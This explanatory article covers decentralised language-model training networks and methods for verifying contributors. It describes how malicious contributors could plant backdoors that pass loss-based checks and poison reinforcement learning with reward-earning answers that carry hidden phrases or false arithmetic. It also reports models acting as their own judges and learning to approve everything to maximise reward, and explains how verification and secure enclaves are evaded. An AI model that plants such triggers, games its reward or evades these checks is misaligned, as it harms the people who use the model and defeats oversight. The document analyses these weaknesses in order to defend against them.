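Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score from each contributor's score, squares the result, and pays contributors in proportion to those squares. The designers wanted someone with ten processors to produce one good update instead of registering ten weak accounts.

Suppose the lowest score is zero. One account that scores 10 has a weight of 10² = 100. If its owner splits the work among ten accounts that score 1 each, their combined weight is 10. But ten undetected copies that each score 10 have a combined weight of 1,000. The last column of the table assumes that the only other contributor scoring above zero is an honest rival who scores 10.

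| What the owner does | Score per account | Combined weight | Owner's share of the pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one account | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| Splits the work among ten accounts | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Sends ten undetected copies | 10 | 1,000 | 91% |

Squaring therefore reduces what people earn if they split their work, but it increases the reward for copies by the same factor as the reward for the original. It also favours large contributors, since an honest person with half their score earns only a quarter as much.

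The copies would affect the model as well as the payments. The first run gave equal weight to the 15 best updates in each round, so ten copies among them would have made up two-thirds of the average. Using the median instead would not have helped, because most of the updates would have been copies.

Contributors also had to trust the validator with the most stake, which, for simplicity, published the list of the 15 best contributors and supplied the model to anyone who joined late. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies an attack in which the server that combines the updates to a federated language model plants a backdoor. No check on contributors would prevent this attack.

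### From 1.2 billion weights to 72 billion

The first run was open to anyone and paid contributors in real tokens. It trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. The designers compared this model with one of similar size that they had trained conventionally. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, and their scores on two other tests were within half a percentage point of each other.

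The open model may have needed more text to reach that result. Lidin and colleagues couldn't measure exactly how much contributors processed, but they estimate between 100 billion and 200 billion tokens of text, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model. The open model improved faster per round in the first half of the run, which suggests that the payments encouraged people to do more than the minimum.

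In separate simulations, Gauntlet gave a higher rating to a contributor who used twice as much data and a lower one to a contributor who had fallen three rounds behind. These simulations are useful tests of whether Gauntlet rewards diligence, but neither contributor was trying to plant anything in the model.

Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, was 60 times larger. Covenant AI, which later left Bittensor, used Gauntlet to train it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Contributors trained for 20 minutes at a time, compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging them.

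The table compares the model with two others that companies or research groups trained in data centres, and with INTELLECT-1, which approved contributors trained over the internet. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% |
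| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% |

This result is impressive for strangers using ordinary internet connections. It shows that open training can produce a competent model at this scale, although LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and the best models are now far ahead of it. The models also used different training data, so the small differences between the first three are weak evidence about the training method.

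On average, 24.4 accounts submitted updates in each round, and Gauntlet accepted 16.9. At least 70 account numbers contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because account numbers on Bittensor can pass from one participant to another. But one participant can also hold several numbers, so there may have been fewer than 70 participants. Extra accounts were expensive if each did its own training, because training required data-centre hardware.

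The open network produced only the base model, which continues text. Covenant AI then turned it into a chatbot outside the network, by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and instructions. The run therefore provides no evidence that strangers can safely be given control of that second stage, which strongly influences how a model treats its users.

### What the loss test can miss

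Gauntlet's loss test measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, and a backdoor has almost no effect on ordinary text. Suppose an update lowers the loss by 0.003 on normal passages but raises it by 5 on passages that contain a trigger. If one passage in a million contains the trigger, the average improvement is

0.999999 × 0.003 − 0.000001 × 5 = 0.002995

The backdoor would barely change the update's score. A validator that tested 1,000 passages would have about a 0.1% chance of encountering the trigger, and a secret trigger might not appear in the data at all.

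A malicious contributor could therefore train on the assigned text, improve the model, earn a high rating and still add a hidden behaviour. Equalizing the size of updates would force the contributor to add it more slowly, but a high rating would keep giving them chances to do so. Neither the Gauntlet paper nor the Covenant-72B paper reports a test against such a contributor.

Gauntlet's designers acknowledge that it remains vulnerable to contributors whose malicious behaviour it doesn't detect, and to a single bad update that arrives before the sender's rating has fallen. They expected equalizing the sizes of updates to help with the second problem. For the first, they note that many of the more sophisticated robust averaging methods slow training or require much more computing.

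Exact recomputation would be a stricter test, but a validator can't reproduce a calculation without knowing its inputs, and Gauntlet lets contributors vary their data and settings to find improvements. IOTA gives up those improvements so that validators can repeat the work.

Later training by a trusted party might weaken a backdoor, but Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor survived a round of safety training more often than not. Covenant AI published intermediate copies of Covenant-72B, so anyone who found a backdoor in the model could go back to an earlier copy, once they had worked out which ones were clean. The published settings imply roughly 5,500 training rounds of about 21 minutes each, or 80 days, so a backdoor planted halfway through would mean repeating about 40 days of work.

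## Accepting training answers from strangers

Contributors use the current model to generate training answers for reinforcement learning. These answers are easier to inspect than model updates because they are ordinary text. A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run submitted code against tests.

Contributors send short texts instead of changes to billions of weights, and they can do most of the work on consumer graphics cards. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report that generating the answers took more than four times as much computing as training on them.

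### Who generates, who checks and who trains

INTELLECT-2 is a model with 32 billion weights that the company Prime Intellect trained in this way, starting from an existing reasoning model called QwQ-32B. The training repeated four steps:

1. A trusted cluster of computers sent the current model to the contributors, which took about 14 minutes.
2. Contributors' machines answered problems that a fixed formula assigned to them, so nobody could pick the easy ones.
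3. Trusted validators checked samples of the work, for example to make sure that the right model had produced the answers and that contributors hadn't cut them short to save effort.
4. The trusted cluster trained the model on the accepted answers. A contributor whose file failed the checks lost stake and had to leave.

Strangers therefore supplied most of the computing, but Prime Intellect decided what went into the model. The company used 285,000 problems, and each answer received a reward of 1 or 0. Code that passed only some of its tests received 0, because partial credit might have encouraged the model to memorise the public tests.

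An automatic check protects the network only if someone trustworthy runs it, but contributors ran the code tests on their own machines. The checks that Jaghouar and colleagues describe confirm that a reported reward is within the permitted range, but they don't include rerunning the tests.

The training raised QwQ-32B's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 76.6 to 78.8 and its score on a coding test from 66.1 to 67.8. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 83.4 to 81.5. The researchers think this small drop happened because they trained only on maths and code, which would explain it without any dishonest contributor.

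Gensyn, another company that develops decentralised training, created SAPO, a method in which each participant trains their own model without a central trainer. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants send one another problems, correct solutions and their models' answers. Each recipient chooses which answers to train on and scores them locally.

The researchers tested SAPO on eight small models, each with half a billion weights. When half of each model's training answers came from the others, the models earned 94% more reward in total than when they trained alone. When three-quarters did, the gain fell to 68%, and the models kept learning things and then forgetting them, partly because weaker models' answers held back the stronger ones.

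Gensyn then ran an open trial with thousands of participants. One type of small model did better in the group than alone after about 175 rounds, while a stronger type did about equally well either way. Participants picked outside answers at random without filtering them. Gensyn used a central judge only to measure how well the models performed.

### Correct answers with something added

Sharing answers spreads bad habits as well as good ones. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this with groups of four models, one of them malicious. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. They trained on school-level maths problems, which some models solved by writing code. Two of the three researchers worked at Gensyn, so the company was publishing evidence against its own approach.

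The malicious participant sent answers that earned the full reward but contained something unwanted. The table shows how often the honest participants' models learned it within 100 rounds, and how well two defences worked.

| What the malicious answers contained | Effect on the honest models | Token-likelihood check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In nearly 100% of answers after about 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
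| A false sum, such as 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% success | Missed it | Let it spread until about round 50, after which the models unlearned it |
| An unnecessary outside code library | In just over 50% of programs | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Correct but needlessly long reasoning | Answers more than doubled in length | Missed it | Missed it |

The false sum also introduced errors into the models' own work. While adding up tickets for fairground rides, one honest model calculated 2 + 2 rides as 5 and arrived at 66 tickets instead of 60. The malicious answers had contained the same mistake but gave a correct final answer, which was all the program checked.

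Withholding the solutions from participants didn't prevent the attack, because the attacker could usually work them out. Models twice as large were also vulnerable, though most of the attacks took longer to succeed.

Other features of the experiment probably make the danger look more immediate than it would be in a large training run. A quarter of the participants were malicious. When everyone answered the same problems, the attack failed if the malicious share was very low, but it still worked at low shares when participants chose their own problems, as they do in SAPO. The learning rate, which scales how far each step moves the weights, was also unusually high, at about 67 times the one used for INTELLECT-2.

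### One score for every word

These attacks work because training gives the whole answer a single score. INTELLECT-2, SAPO and Blagoev and colleagues' experiments all used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a variant of it. It compares several answers to the same problem:

score = (answer's reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive score makes every token in the answer more likely, and a negative score makes them all less likely. An irrelevant phrase in a correct answer therefore gets the same credit as the arithmetic.

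Suppose a group has twelve answers to one problem, three of them from a malicious participant. All three are correct and contain the phrase. The effect depends on how many of the nine honest answers are correct.

| Correct honest answers | Score for each correct answer | Share of correct answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | +1.73 | 100% |
| 3 of 9 | +1.00 | 50% |
| 6 of 9 | +0.58 | 33% |
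| 9 of 9 | 0 | 25% |

The attack is strongest while the honest models are still bad at the task, because the malicious answers are then the only good examples. Once every answer in a group is correct, the model learns nothing from the group, so training stops reinforcing the phrase. Training doesn't remove the phrase either, because including it never lowers an answer's reward.

Robust averaging rules for model updates discard values that look unusual. Doing the same with training answers would work poorly, because early in training a struggling model needs to learn from rare correct answers. Blagoev and colleagues also tried penalising the models for moving too far from their original behaviour, but this barely slowed the attack and made ordinary learning worse.

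### What the two defences missed

The token-likelihood check tests whether the current model could plausibly have written the answer. The recipient runs the text through its own copy of the model and rejects the answer if any token is not among the 50 most likely at that point. This catches a strange phrase or an unfamiliar library, but it misses the false sum because "5" is a plausible enough continuation of "2 + 2 =" for a small model. It also can't catch padded answers that the model did write.

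This defence requires everyone to use the same model, so it doesn't work for a mixed group like Gensyn's. Exact recomputation would be stricter, but it has the same requirement.

The other defence has a separate judge model check each answer for mistakes and irrelevant material. An answer the judge rejects earns nothing, even if its final result is correct. The main judge was a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 that wrote down its criticisms before deciding. The researchers also tried it without written criticisms, as well as smaller and larger models.

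| Judge | Accepted answers with the phrase | Accepted answers with the false sum | Accepted good solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights, with criticisms | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion weights, verdict only | 86% | 19.44% | 95% |
| 7 billion weights, with criticisms | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion weights, with criticisms | 37% | 1.23% | 96% |

The largest judge was the best at arithmetic but often missed the phrase, perhaps because it focused on the task. The main judge was much better at spotting the phrase but rejected a quarter of the good solutions. If 100 of 1,000 correct answers contained the phrase, the main judge would accept about four of them and reject about 227 of the 900 honest answers. A network can discard the rejected answers and generate more. If it also slashed the contributors who submitted them, about 70% of its penalties would be for honest work.

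Neither defence stopped the padded answers, because a long explanation may just be thorough. A network can also set a length limit. INTELLECT-2 did something similar by giving each problem a target length, and every token above or below it reduced the reward by 0.0003. An answer 2,000 tokens too long would lose 0.6. The rule was meant to let users control how long the model thinks, but it would also make padding less rewarding. The models hadn't learned to keep to their targets by the end of the run.

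None of the attackers in these tests tried to get around the defences. Blagoev and colleagues warn that an attacker could add text designed to persuade the judge.

### Why a model shouldn't judge for itself

A separate judge requires extra computing, so the researchers also had participants use the models they were training as judges. At first the models rarely gave a clear verdict because they wrote gibberish. In every run, they eventually answered "yes" to everything.

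A model that maximises its reward learns to accept everything, because accepting a correct answer earns a reward even if the answer contains something malicious. Rejecting the answer earns nothing, even when refusing was right. To train a better judge, someone would have to supply examples of malicious answers and label them as malicious.

Participants who are paid for how much their models improve on the task would have the same incentive. They would lose useful training material if they rejected a suspicious but correct answer, while the harm from accepting it might fall on the people who later use the model.

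### Grail, and what happened when money was involved

Blagoev and colleagues knew of no active system of this kind that paid its contributors, but Grail did so on Bittensor. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, developed Grail. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes the first version, in which miners generated answers to assigned maths problems, validators checked samples of them, and a central trainer updated the model about every six minutes.

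Contributors soon found ways to cheat. Some had a smaller model write the answers, then ran the text through the correct model to produce the evidence that validators required. Others changed the first few words of an answer to give away the solution, so the model no longer had to work anything out and the answers became much shorter. The final results could still be correct in both cases.

Grail responded by checking the probability that the correct model would assign to each token in an answer. This check sometimes flagged honest work, so Grail banned a miner only if a large fraction of its sampled answers failed. The ban lasted about two hours. That seems a reasonable way to deal with miners who cheat on most of their answers to save money, but someone who altered only a few answers could stay below the threshold.

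In the first version, the trainer also used answers that validators were still checking. Templar Research argues that a cheat could affect only one six-minute window before detection, and reports that this didn't destabilise training. But banning a miner doesn't remove what the model has already learned from its answers. In a later version, the trainer used only answers from files that had passed validation, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026).

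Gauntlet squares its scores so that miners don't gain by splitting work among several accounts. Grail used a steeper rule, with payments proportional to the fourth power of each miner's output. Ten accounts that divided one miner's work equally would together earn a thousandth as much as a single account. The rule also heavily penalized small contributors. The default software produced about 128 answers per window on one data-centre processor, while the top miner submitted more than 7,000 and would therefore earn nearly nine million times as much.

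Grail's training improved a model with 1.5 billion weights from 12.7% to 47.6% on a set of competition maths problems, and from 57.9% to 72.2% on school-level ones. This was a single run, but the final scores were close to those from a comparable conventional run. Miahi and Belilovsky later used anonymous contributors to train models with 7 billion weights, and report gains of about 50 percentage points in both maths and coding. These scores count correct answers, so they would be much the same if the models had also learned to add a phrase or an unnecessary library.

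In April 2026 Covenant AI announced it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), the company accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to its subnets, and said it would continue its work elsewhere. Index.vn reported that Steeves replied that the company's three subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all their payments. It is therefore unclear how long Grail kept paying contributors.

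Other paid training has continued on Bittensor. TAO Times' *Breaking of the Covenant* describes Affine, which pays people to further train the current best model, and says that the resulting models now beat the base models on every major benchmark. Affine's contributors train the model themselves, so its results are weak evidence of whether a network can safely train on strangers' answers.

### A correct answer can still be a bad one

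Suppose someone asks a chatbot to calculate the monthly payment on a loan. A program can check the number. But the chatbot may also talk down to the person, claim to have looked up an interest rate it never checked, or recommend a particular lender. If the program checks only the number, training rewards these behaviors along with the correct arithmetic.

Side effects can be even harder to check because they may come later. An outside code library can be harmless throughout training, so every test passes and a careful reader finds nothing wrong. Its owner can change it once people are using the model.

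People who read a sample of the answers can catch some of what the programs miss. If a quarter of the answers contain a strange phrase, a person who reads 20 at random has a 99.7% chance of seeing it. If only one answer in 10,000 recommends the lender, a person who reads 1,000 has about a 10% chance of finding an example.

Automatic checks can therefore replace human raters for the final answer to a maths problem, and for other requirements that someone has turned into a test. To teach a model tact or honesty, a network still needs people's judgments, or a reward model trained on them, so it again has to deal with false preference data. Amico and colleagues suggest that participants who train image models could each reward pictures according to their own taste. They would not need to agree on a standard, but they would then have no shared standard for telling a dishonest participant from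 one with unusual taste.

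## Checking that the promised computation was done

A network can at least check that a contributor ran the model or training it was paid to run, whatever the answers are worth. Some of Grail's miners ran a smaller model instead because it was cheaper. The five main ways to check differ mostly in what they cost and whom the checker has to trust.

### Repeating a sample

The simplest method is to repeat some of the work. After a contributor submits results, a checker repeats a few chosen by random draw and compares the results. The contributor has to submit everything before the draw, because otherwise they could do only the chosen parts honestly. Participants have to trust both the checker and the draw. Repeating 5% of the work raises the computing bill by about 5%.

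Sampling is much better at catching a contributor who skips many steps than one who falsifies a single step. Suppose a training run has 1,024 steps and the checker repeats ten of them at random. The checker has about a 65% chance of catching a contributor who skipped a tenth of the steps, but only about a 1% chance of catching one who falsified a single step. A large stake can make up for a low chance of detection, as it can with audited raters, but only if the contributor cares about losing the money.

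Checking a model's text is faster than generating it because the model writes one token at a time, while a checker who already has the text can process all the tokens at once. Jaghouar and colleagues report that their checks on INTELLECT-2's contributors ran up to 100 times faster than the original computation.

### Why two honest results can differ

A checker who repeats the work on a different chip will often get a slightly different result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it gets 1,004 each time and rounds back to 1,000. If it adds the 4s together first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they do billions of additions, and how they group them depends on the chip's design and on how many other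 requests it is handling.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with random word choice turned off, produced 80 different answers. A checker who required identical answers would therefore accuse honest people, while one who allowed small differences could miss small cheats.

*DiFR* makes that room much smaller. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so the checker and the contributor agree on the random numbers in advance. The checker then runs a trusted copy of the model to see which token it would have picked at each point. More than 98% of the tokens match, and where they don't, there are usually only two or three alternatives. With 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish the proper model from one with its weights compressed to four bits each, a common way to save money.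 The test worked less well on a 30-billion-weight model when the contributor and the checker used different chips and the only cheat was a slight change in how randomly the model chose its words.

### Letting two contributors argue

Repeating a few steps won't settle who is right about a long training run. In refereed delegation, the network gives the whole job to two contributors and investigates only if their results differ. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, most of them at Gensyn, adapted this older idea to machine learning in *Verde* (2025). The referee needs far less computing power than the contributors.

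Suppose Gita and Hugo each claim to have run the same 1,024 training steps from the same starting model, but Hugo falsified step 700, so their final models differ. Each kept a hash of the model after every step, and the hashes would differ if even one weight did. Their models match at the start and differ at the end, so there must be a step that they began with the same model and finished with different ones. The referee finds that step by repeatedly comparing their hashes halfway through the part still in dispute.

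| Comparison | Hashes compared after step | Do they match? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

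Ten halvings are enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A run of a million steps would take only 20.

The referee could now repeat step 700, but even one step of a large model may be too much for a modest computer. Verde therefore has Gita and Hugo send hashes for every operation within the step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The referee finds the first operation where they disagree and carries it out to see who was wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

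With Verde, Gita and Hugo would each save a limited number of checkpoints and send all their hashes at once, instead of halving the run. This is quicker than hashing the model after all 1,024 steps, which would take more than four hours for a model with 8 billion weights, at about 15 seconds per hash. With a checkpoint every 32 steps, the first comparison would narrow the dispute to 32 steps. Gita and Hugo would then repeat only those steps, about 3% of the run, and a second comparison would find step 700.

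All of this requires honest contributors to get exactly the same numbers. Verde's companion software, RepOps, makes every chip add in the same order. On the largest model tested, Llama-3.1-8B, this increased computing time by 98% for answering prompts and 126% for fine-tuning. Two contributors fine-tuning the model would therefore together use about 4.5 times as much computing time as one ordinary run. RepOps also worked only on a single graphics processor and with 32-bit numbers, whereas large models train on many processors and usually with shorter numbers.

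In *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have the trainer record how it rounded certain numbers, so that an auditor can round them the same way. This added only 20% to 40% to the training time of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. But according to Arun and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-weight version needed 18 MB of rounding records per step, or about 18 GB for 1,024 steps.

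Refereed delegation gives the right result if at least one contributor is honest, a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. It can still fail in a permissionless network. If one party has 40% of the accounts and the network picks two at random, that party gets both places in 16% of jobs. It can then submit the same false result twice, so there is no dispute to settle. Adding a third contributor cuts this to 6.4% of jobs but raises the cost by half. Arun and colleagues also warn that seemingly separate contributors may share a fault if they rent machines in the same data centre.

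### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

Some checks don't need exact agreement. *TOPLOC* (2025), by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues at Prime Intellect, introduced the fingerprints that the company used for INTELLECT-2. As the model generates text, the contributor records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last internal layer and their positions. The record takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kB for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The checker runs the finished text through another copy of the model and accepts the fingerprint if the numbers are close enough. In tests on models with 8 billion to 10 billion weights, the method tolerated the differences between types of chip.

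The checker needs a full copy of the model, and everyone else has to trust the checker or repeat the check. Karvonen and colleagues point out a more serious problem, which is that a fingerprint shows only that the text and the numbers belong together. A contributor can write any text, run it through the correct model afterwards and submit a perfect fingerprint. Grail's miners passed off a smaller model's answers this way. The agreed random numbers in *DiFR* make this much harder, because the smaller model would have to pick the same tokens as the larger one.

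Karvonen and colleagues also found TOPLOC's threshold too loose to detect subtle changes such as compressed weights. Fingerprints don't suit training either. According to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, small rounding differences grow from step to step until even two honest trainers produce significantly different models.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how this works for a chatbot. The provider publishes a commitment to the model, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends each response with a proof that the committed model produced it. This would expose a middleman who secretly used a cheaper model.

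To make the proof, software turns the model's calculation into an enormous set of equations, and the provider shows that the committed weights satisfy them for this prompt and this answer. The checker can verify the proof without having the model or trusting the provider or its hardware. It still has to trust the cryptography and the software that wrote the equations, because one missing equation could let a false answer through.

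In early 2025, Arun and colleagues wrote that making one of these proofs cost at least 10,000 times as much as running the program. The cost has since fallen quickly. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026*, an announcement of a research talk, reports that a proof for GPT-2 takes 1.5 seconds per token, down from an hour three years earlier. Anthropic's FlashProve is a prototype for models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many of the largest now do. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model. At that rate, proving a dollar's worth of answers would cost $70 to $95, which may be acceptable for a few important answers but not for millions of training answers.

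In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) proved the output of a Gemma 3 model at 86 tokens a minute, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 12 minutes to prove. Checking a proof took at most 3.7 seconds.

Attestable, a start-up, has reported 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, a much larger model, on a single data-centre processor. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that the company hasn't named its proof system, published the total proving time or released anything that would let others repeat the test. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a way to split the work into small proofs and merge them. It says this method could handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

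A network can also save money by proving only part of a calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to every intermediate number, then reveals only those along randomly chosen paths through the model. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a full calculation by Llama-2-7B. The new proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM. Because the method checks only a sample, it may miss a small change outside the chosen paths.

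### Proving that training happened

Training is harder to prove because it consists of many steps, each of which also changes the weights. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a substitute for a full proof that takes less computation. The trainer saved copies of the model along the way, and a checker repeated the parts of training that had changed it most, on the theory that honest training usually makes small changes. A cheat who knows this has a reason to do the largest steps honestly and fake the small ones. Arun and colleagues cite "Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think", a 2023 paper by Fang and colleagues, and write that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks.

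*PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025) proposes checking the result of training instead of the steps. The blockchain picks a miner at random, with better odds for those with more stake, and the miner trains until the model's loss falls by a set amount. The miner then publishes a hash of the full model and a copy compressed to four bits per weight. Other accounts check that the compressed copy has a lower loss on a random sample of data. Later, the miner must reveal one randomly chosen piece of the full model, and the others check it against the compressed copy. The update goes through if accounts with two-thirds of the stake approve it. Otherwise, the miner loses some stake.

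Orlicki estimates that checking would take 10 to 100 times less computation than training, but hasn't measured this on a working network. The random draw is also weak protection against a small change. A full copy of GPT-3 takes about 700 GB, or 70,000 pieces of 10 MB each, so a miner who altered one piece would have a 1 in 70,000 chance of having to reveal it. Orlicki acknowledges that one piece is unlikely to expose a sophisticated forgery and suggests drawing several. A model that had improved on ordinary text and gained a backdoor would pass PoGO, as it would Gauntlet's loss test.

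Zero-knowledge proofs of training are stricter but still far from practical for a long run. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier system that took about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 1,024 steps would take about three days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for models of up to 13 billion weights by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding up the results, without proving a complete run.

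Most such proofs also require whole-number arithmetic, so they cover a converted version of the model, not the rounded calculation that graphics processors perform. That hardly matters for answering prompts if everyone agrees to use the converted version. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove what the processors did. The trainer would commit to the data, starting weights and method in advance, then publish hashes during training and prove randomly chosen parts of it on demand. They estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs, and that a working version is about three years away.

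The design suits a company with one large data centre much better than a network of strangers. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or training spread over several sites. It also relies on a device or certified network card that monitors the traffic between machines, because a trainer could otherwise invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened. Strangers training at home would have to let someone install and inspect that equipment.

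### Hardware that signs what it ran

Secure hardware avoids both the repeated computation and the compute-heavy proofs. *TEE.fail*, a page from Georgia Tech, describes trusted execution environments as sealed areas that should protect data and programs even from someone with full control of the machine. The chip has a secret key, which the manufacturer vouches for. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and signs a statement that this program is running inside the sealed area. The checker only has to verify the signature. Programs run at close to normal speed, so this method can handle very large models. According to noze, Google already uses it in a service that runs AI models on users' private data.

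The checker has to trust the manufacturer and believe that nobody has extracted the key. In October 2025, TEE.fail extracted such keys, including some from fully updated Intel and AMD processors. The attack used a small device, placed between a memory chip and the motherboard, to watch the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the parts cost less than $1,000, and that the stolen keys also let an attacker run AI work without protection on Nvidia processors that were supposed to be secure. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes, but the attacker must also control the core of the operating system.

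*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces this attack and another from 2025, Battering RAM, to the same design choice. The chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can recognise when data repeats. Only new hardware can fix that. Intel (2025) responded that its protection is not meant to cover such physical attacks, and Nvidia also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

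That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud company that keeps its machines behind locked doors. In a permissionless network, however, the person with a reason to cheat owns the machine and can open it at home. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres are safer, but a network that accepted only machines in them would need someone to certify where each machine is. An attacker may not even need to open the machine, since *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors using software alone.

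### What a valid proof establishes

If the cryptography is sound and nobody has broken the chip, a valid proof shows that a given program ran on a given input and produced the stated output.

Proving that a computation was done correctly doesn't show that a rating was sincere. A proof can show that the network's software received a click for answer A and recorded it correctly, but the rater may prefer B. It also can't show that a person made the choice without help, because it covers only the computation included in it, and a chatbot on the rater's other screen isn't part of that.

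A proof of training also can't establish that the data were clean. Rando and Tramèr poisoned reward models through ordinary training on false comparisons, so a proof of that training would have been valid.

A proof also can't show that the program was a wise choice. Gensyn's Judge scores AI answers with a fixed model and uses Verde so that anyone can confirm each verdict. *Introducing Judge* stresses that users don't have to trust whoever runs the system. The checks do prevent the operator from swapping the model or changing a score. But if the model overrates long answers, everyone who checks the score will confirm the same mistake.

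### Proving the count, the credentials and the audit

A defender of these proofs could reply that a network can prove much more than that a model was run. Raters often have to trust whoever combines their ratings. A network could instead publish a hash of every rating and prove that the result follows from the full list under the agreed rule. Raters could confirm that their own ratings were on the list, and the operator couldn't secretly drop some or count a friend's twice. Combining ratings takes far less computing than running a large model, so the computing needed for a proof would be a much smaller obstacle.

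Identity credentials can work similarly. A rater could prove that they hold a valid credential and have used it for no more than 20 comparisons, without revealing who they are. The network could prove that it chose which ratings to audit by a fair draw and applied the same penalty to everyone who failed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that trainers prove their data passed through an agreed filter.

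These are substantial gains because they limit what the operator can do, and many defences against dishonest contributors assume an honest operator. But these gains don't make the contributors honest. If someone rents credentials and submits false comparisons under each one, every credential will be valid and the count will be correct. An audit record could prove that an expert rejected a rating, but not that the expert was right. Proof that a filter ran is of little use if the filter misses most of the poisoned data.

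Proofs also make it harder to depart from a bad rule. If the agreed rule is a majority vote and most raters prefer long answers, an operator who notices the bias can't quietly correct for it, because the corrected result would fail the check. That protects contributors from a dishonest operator, but it also means an honest one can't repair the model unless the network has agreed who may change the rule.

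## Keeping someone able to stop and correct the model

Correcting a faulty model takes several powers. Someone has to see what went into the model, test it, refuse or undo an update, stop the training or the payments, and answer for any harm. A company's management usually holds all five powers, while an open network divides them among people who may never have met. The table shows who holds each one when Gauntlet trains a model on Bittensor.

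| Power | Who holds it | What contributors can check |
|---|---|---|
| See what went in | Anyone can download the updates, but only the senders know what data they used | Which account sent an update, and when |
| Test the model | Validators, and anyone else with enough computing power | Whether they get the same result |
| Refuse or undo an update | The validator with the most stake | Whether its choices match the published scores |
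| Stop training or payment | Validators acting together, the subnet's owner, or three keyholders | That payments stopped, but often not why |
| Answer for harm | Nobody has clearly accepted this | Very little |

### Choosing the version everyone trains

Lidin and colleagues had each contributor put updates in their own online storage and publish a key that let anyone read them. The storage company timestamped each file on arrival. But contributors control their own storage, so the network has to keep copies for the evidence to last.

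In Gauntlet's first run, the validator with the most stake could in effect undo an update, because it supplied the model and the list of accepted contributors. If it went back to last week's copy of the model, contributors would have to do the same or fail Gauntlet's check on their copies and lose pay.

Correction can therefore be quick, but contributors have the same reason to follow a bad choice. Someone who bought enough tokens could also take over the role. Contributors can compare the list with the published scores and test the updates themselves, but they can't replace a list they think is wrong. The designers say later versions could divide this role.

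### Ways to stop the money

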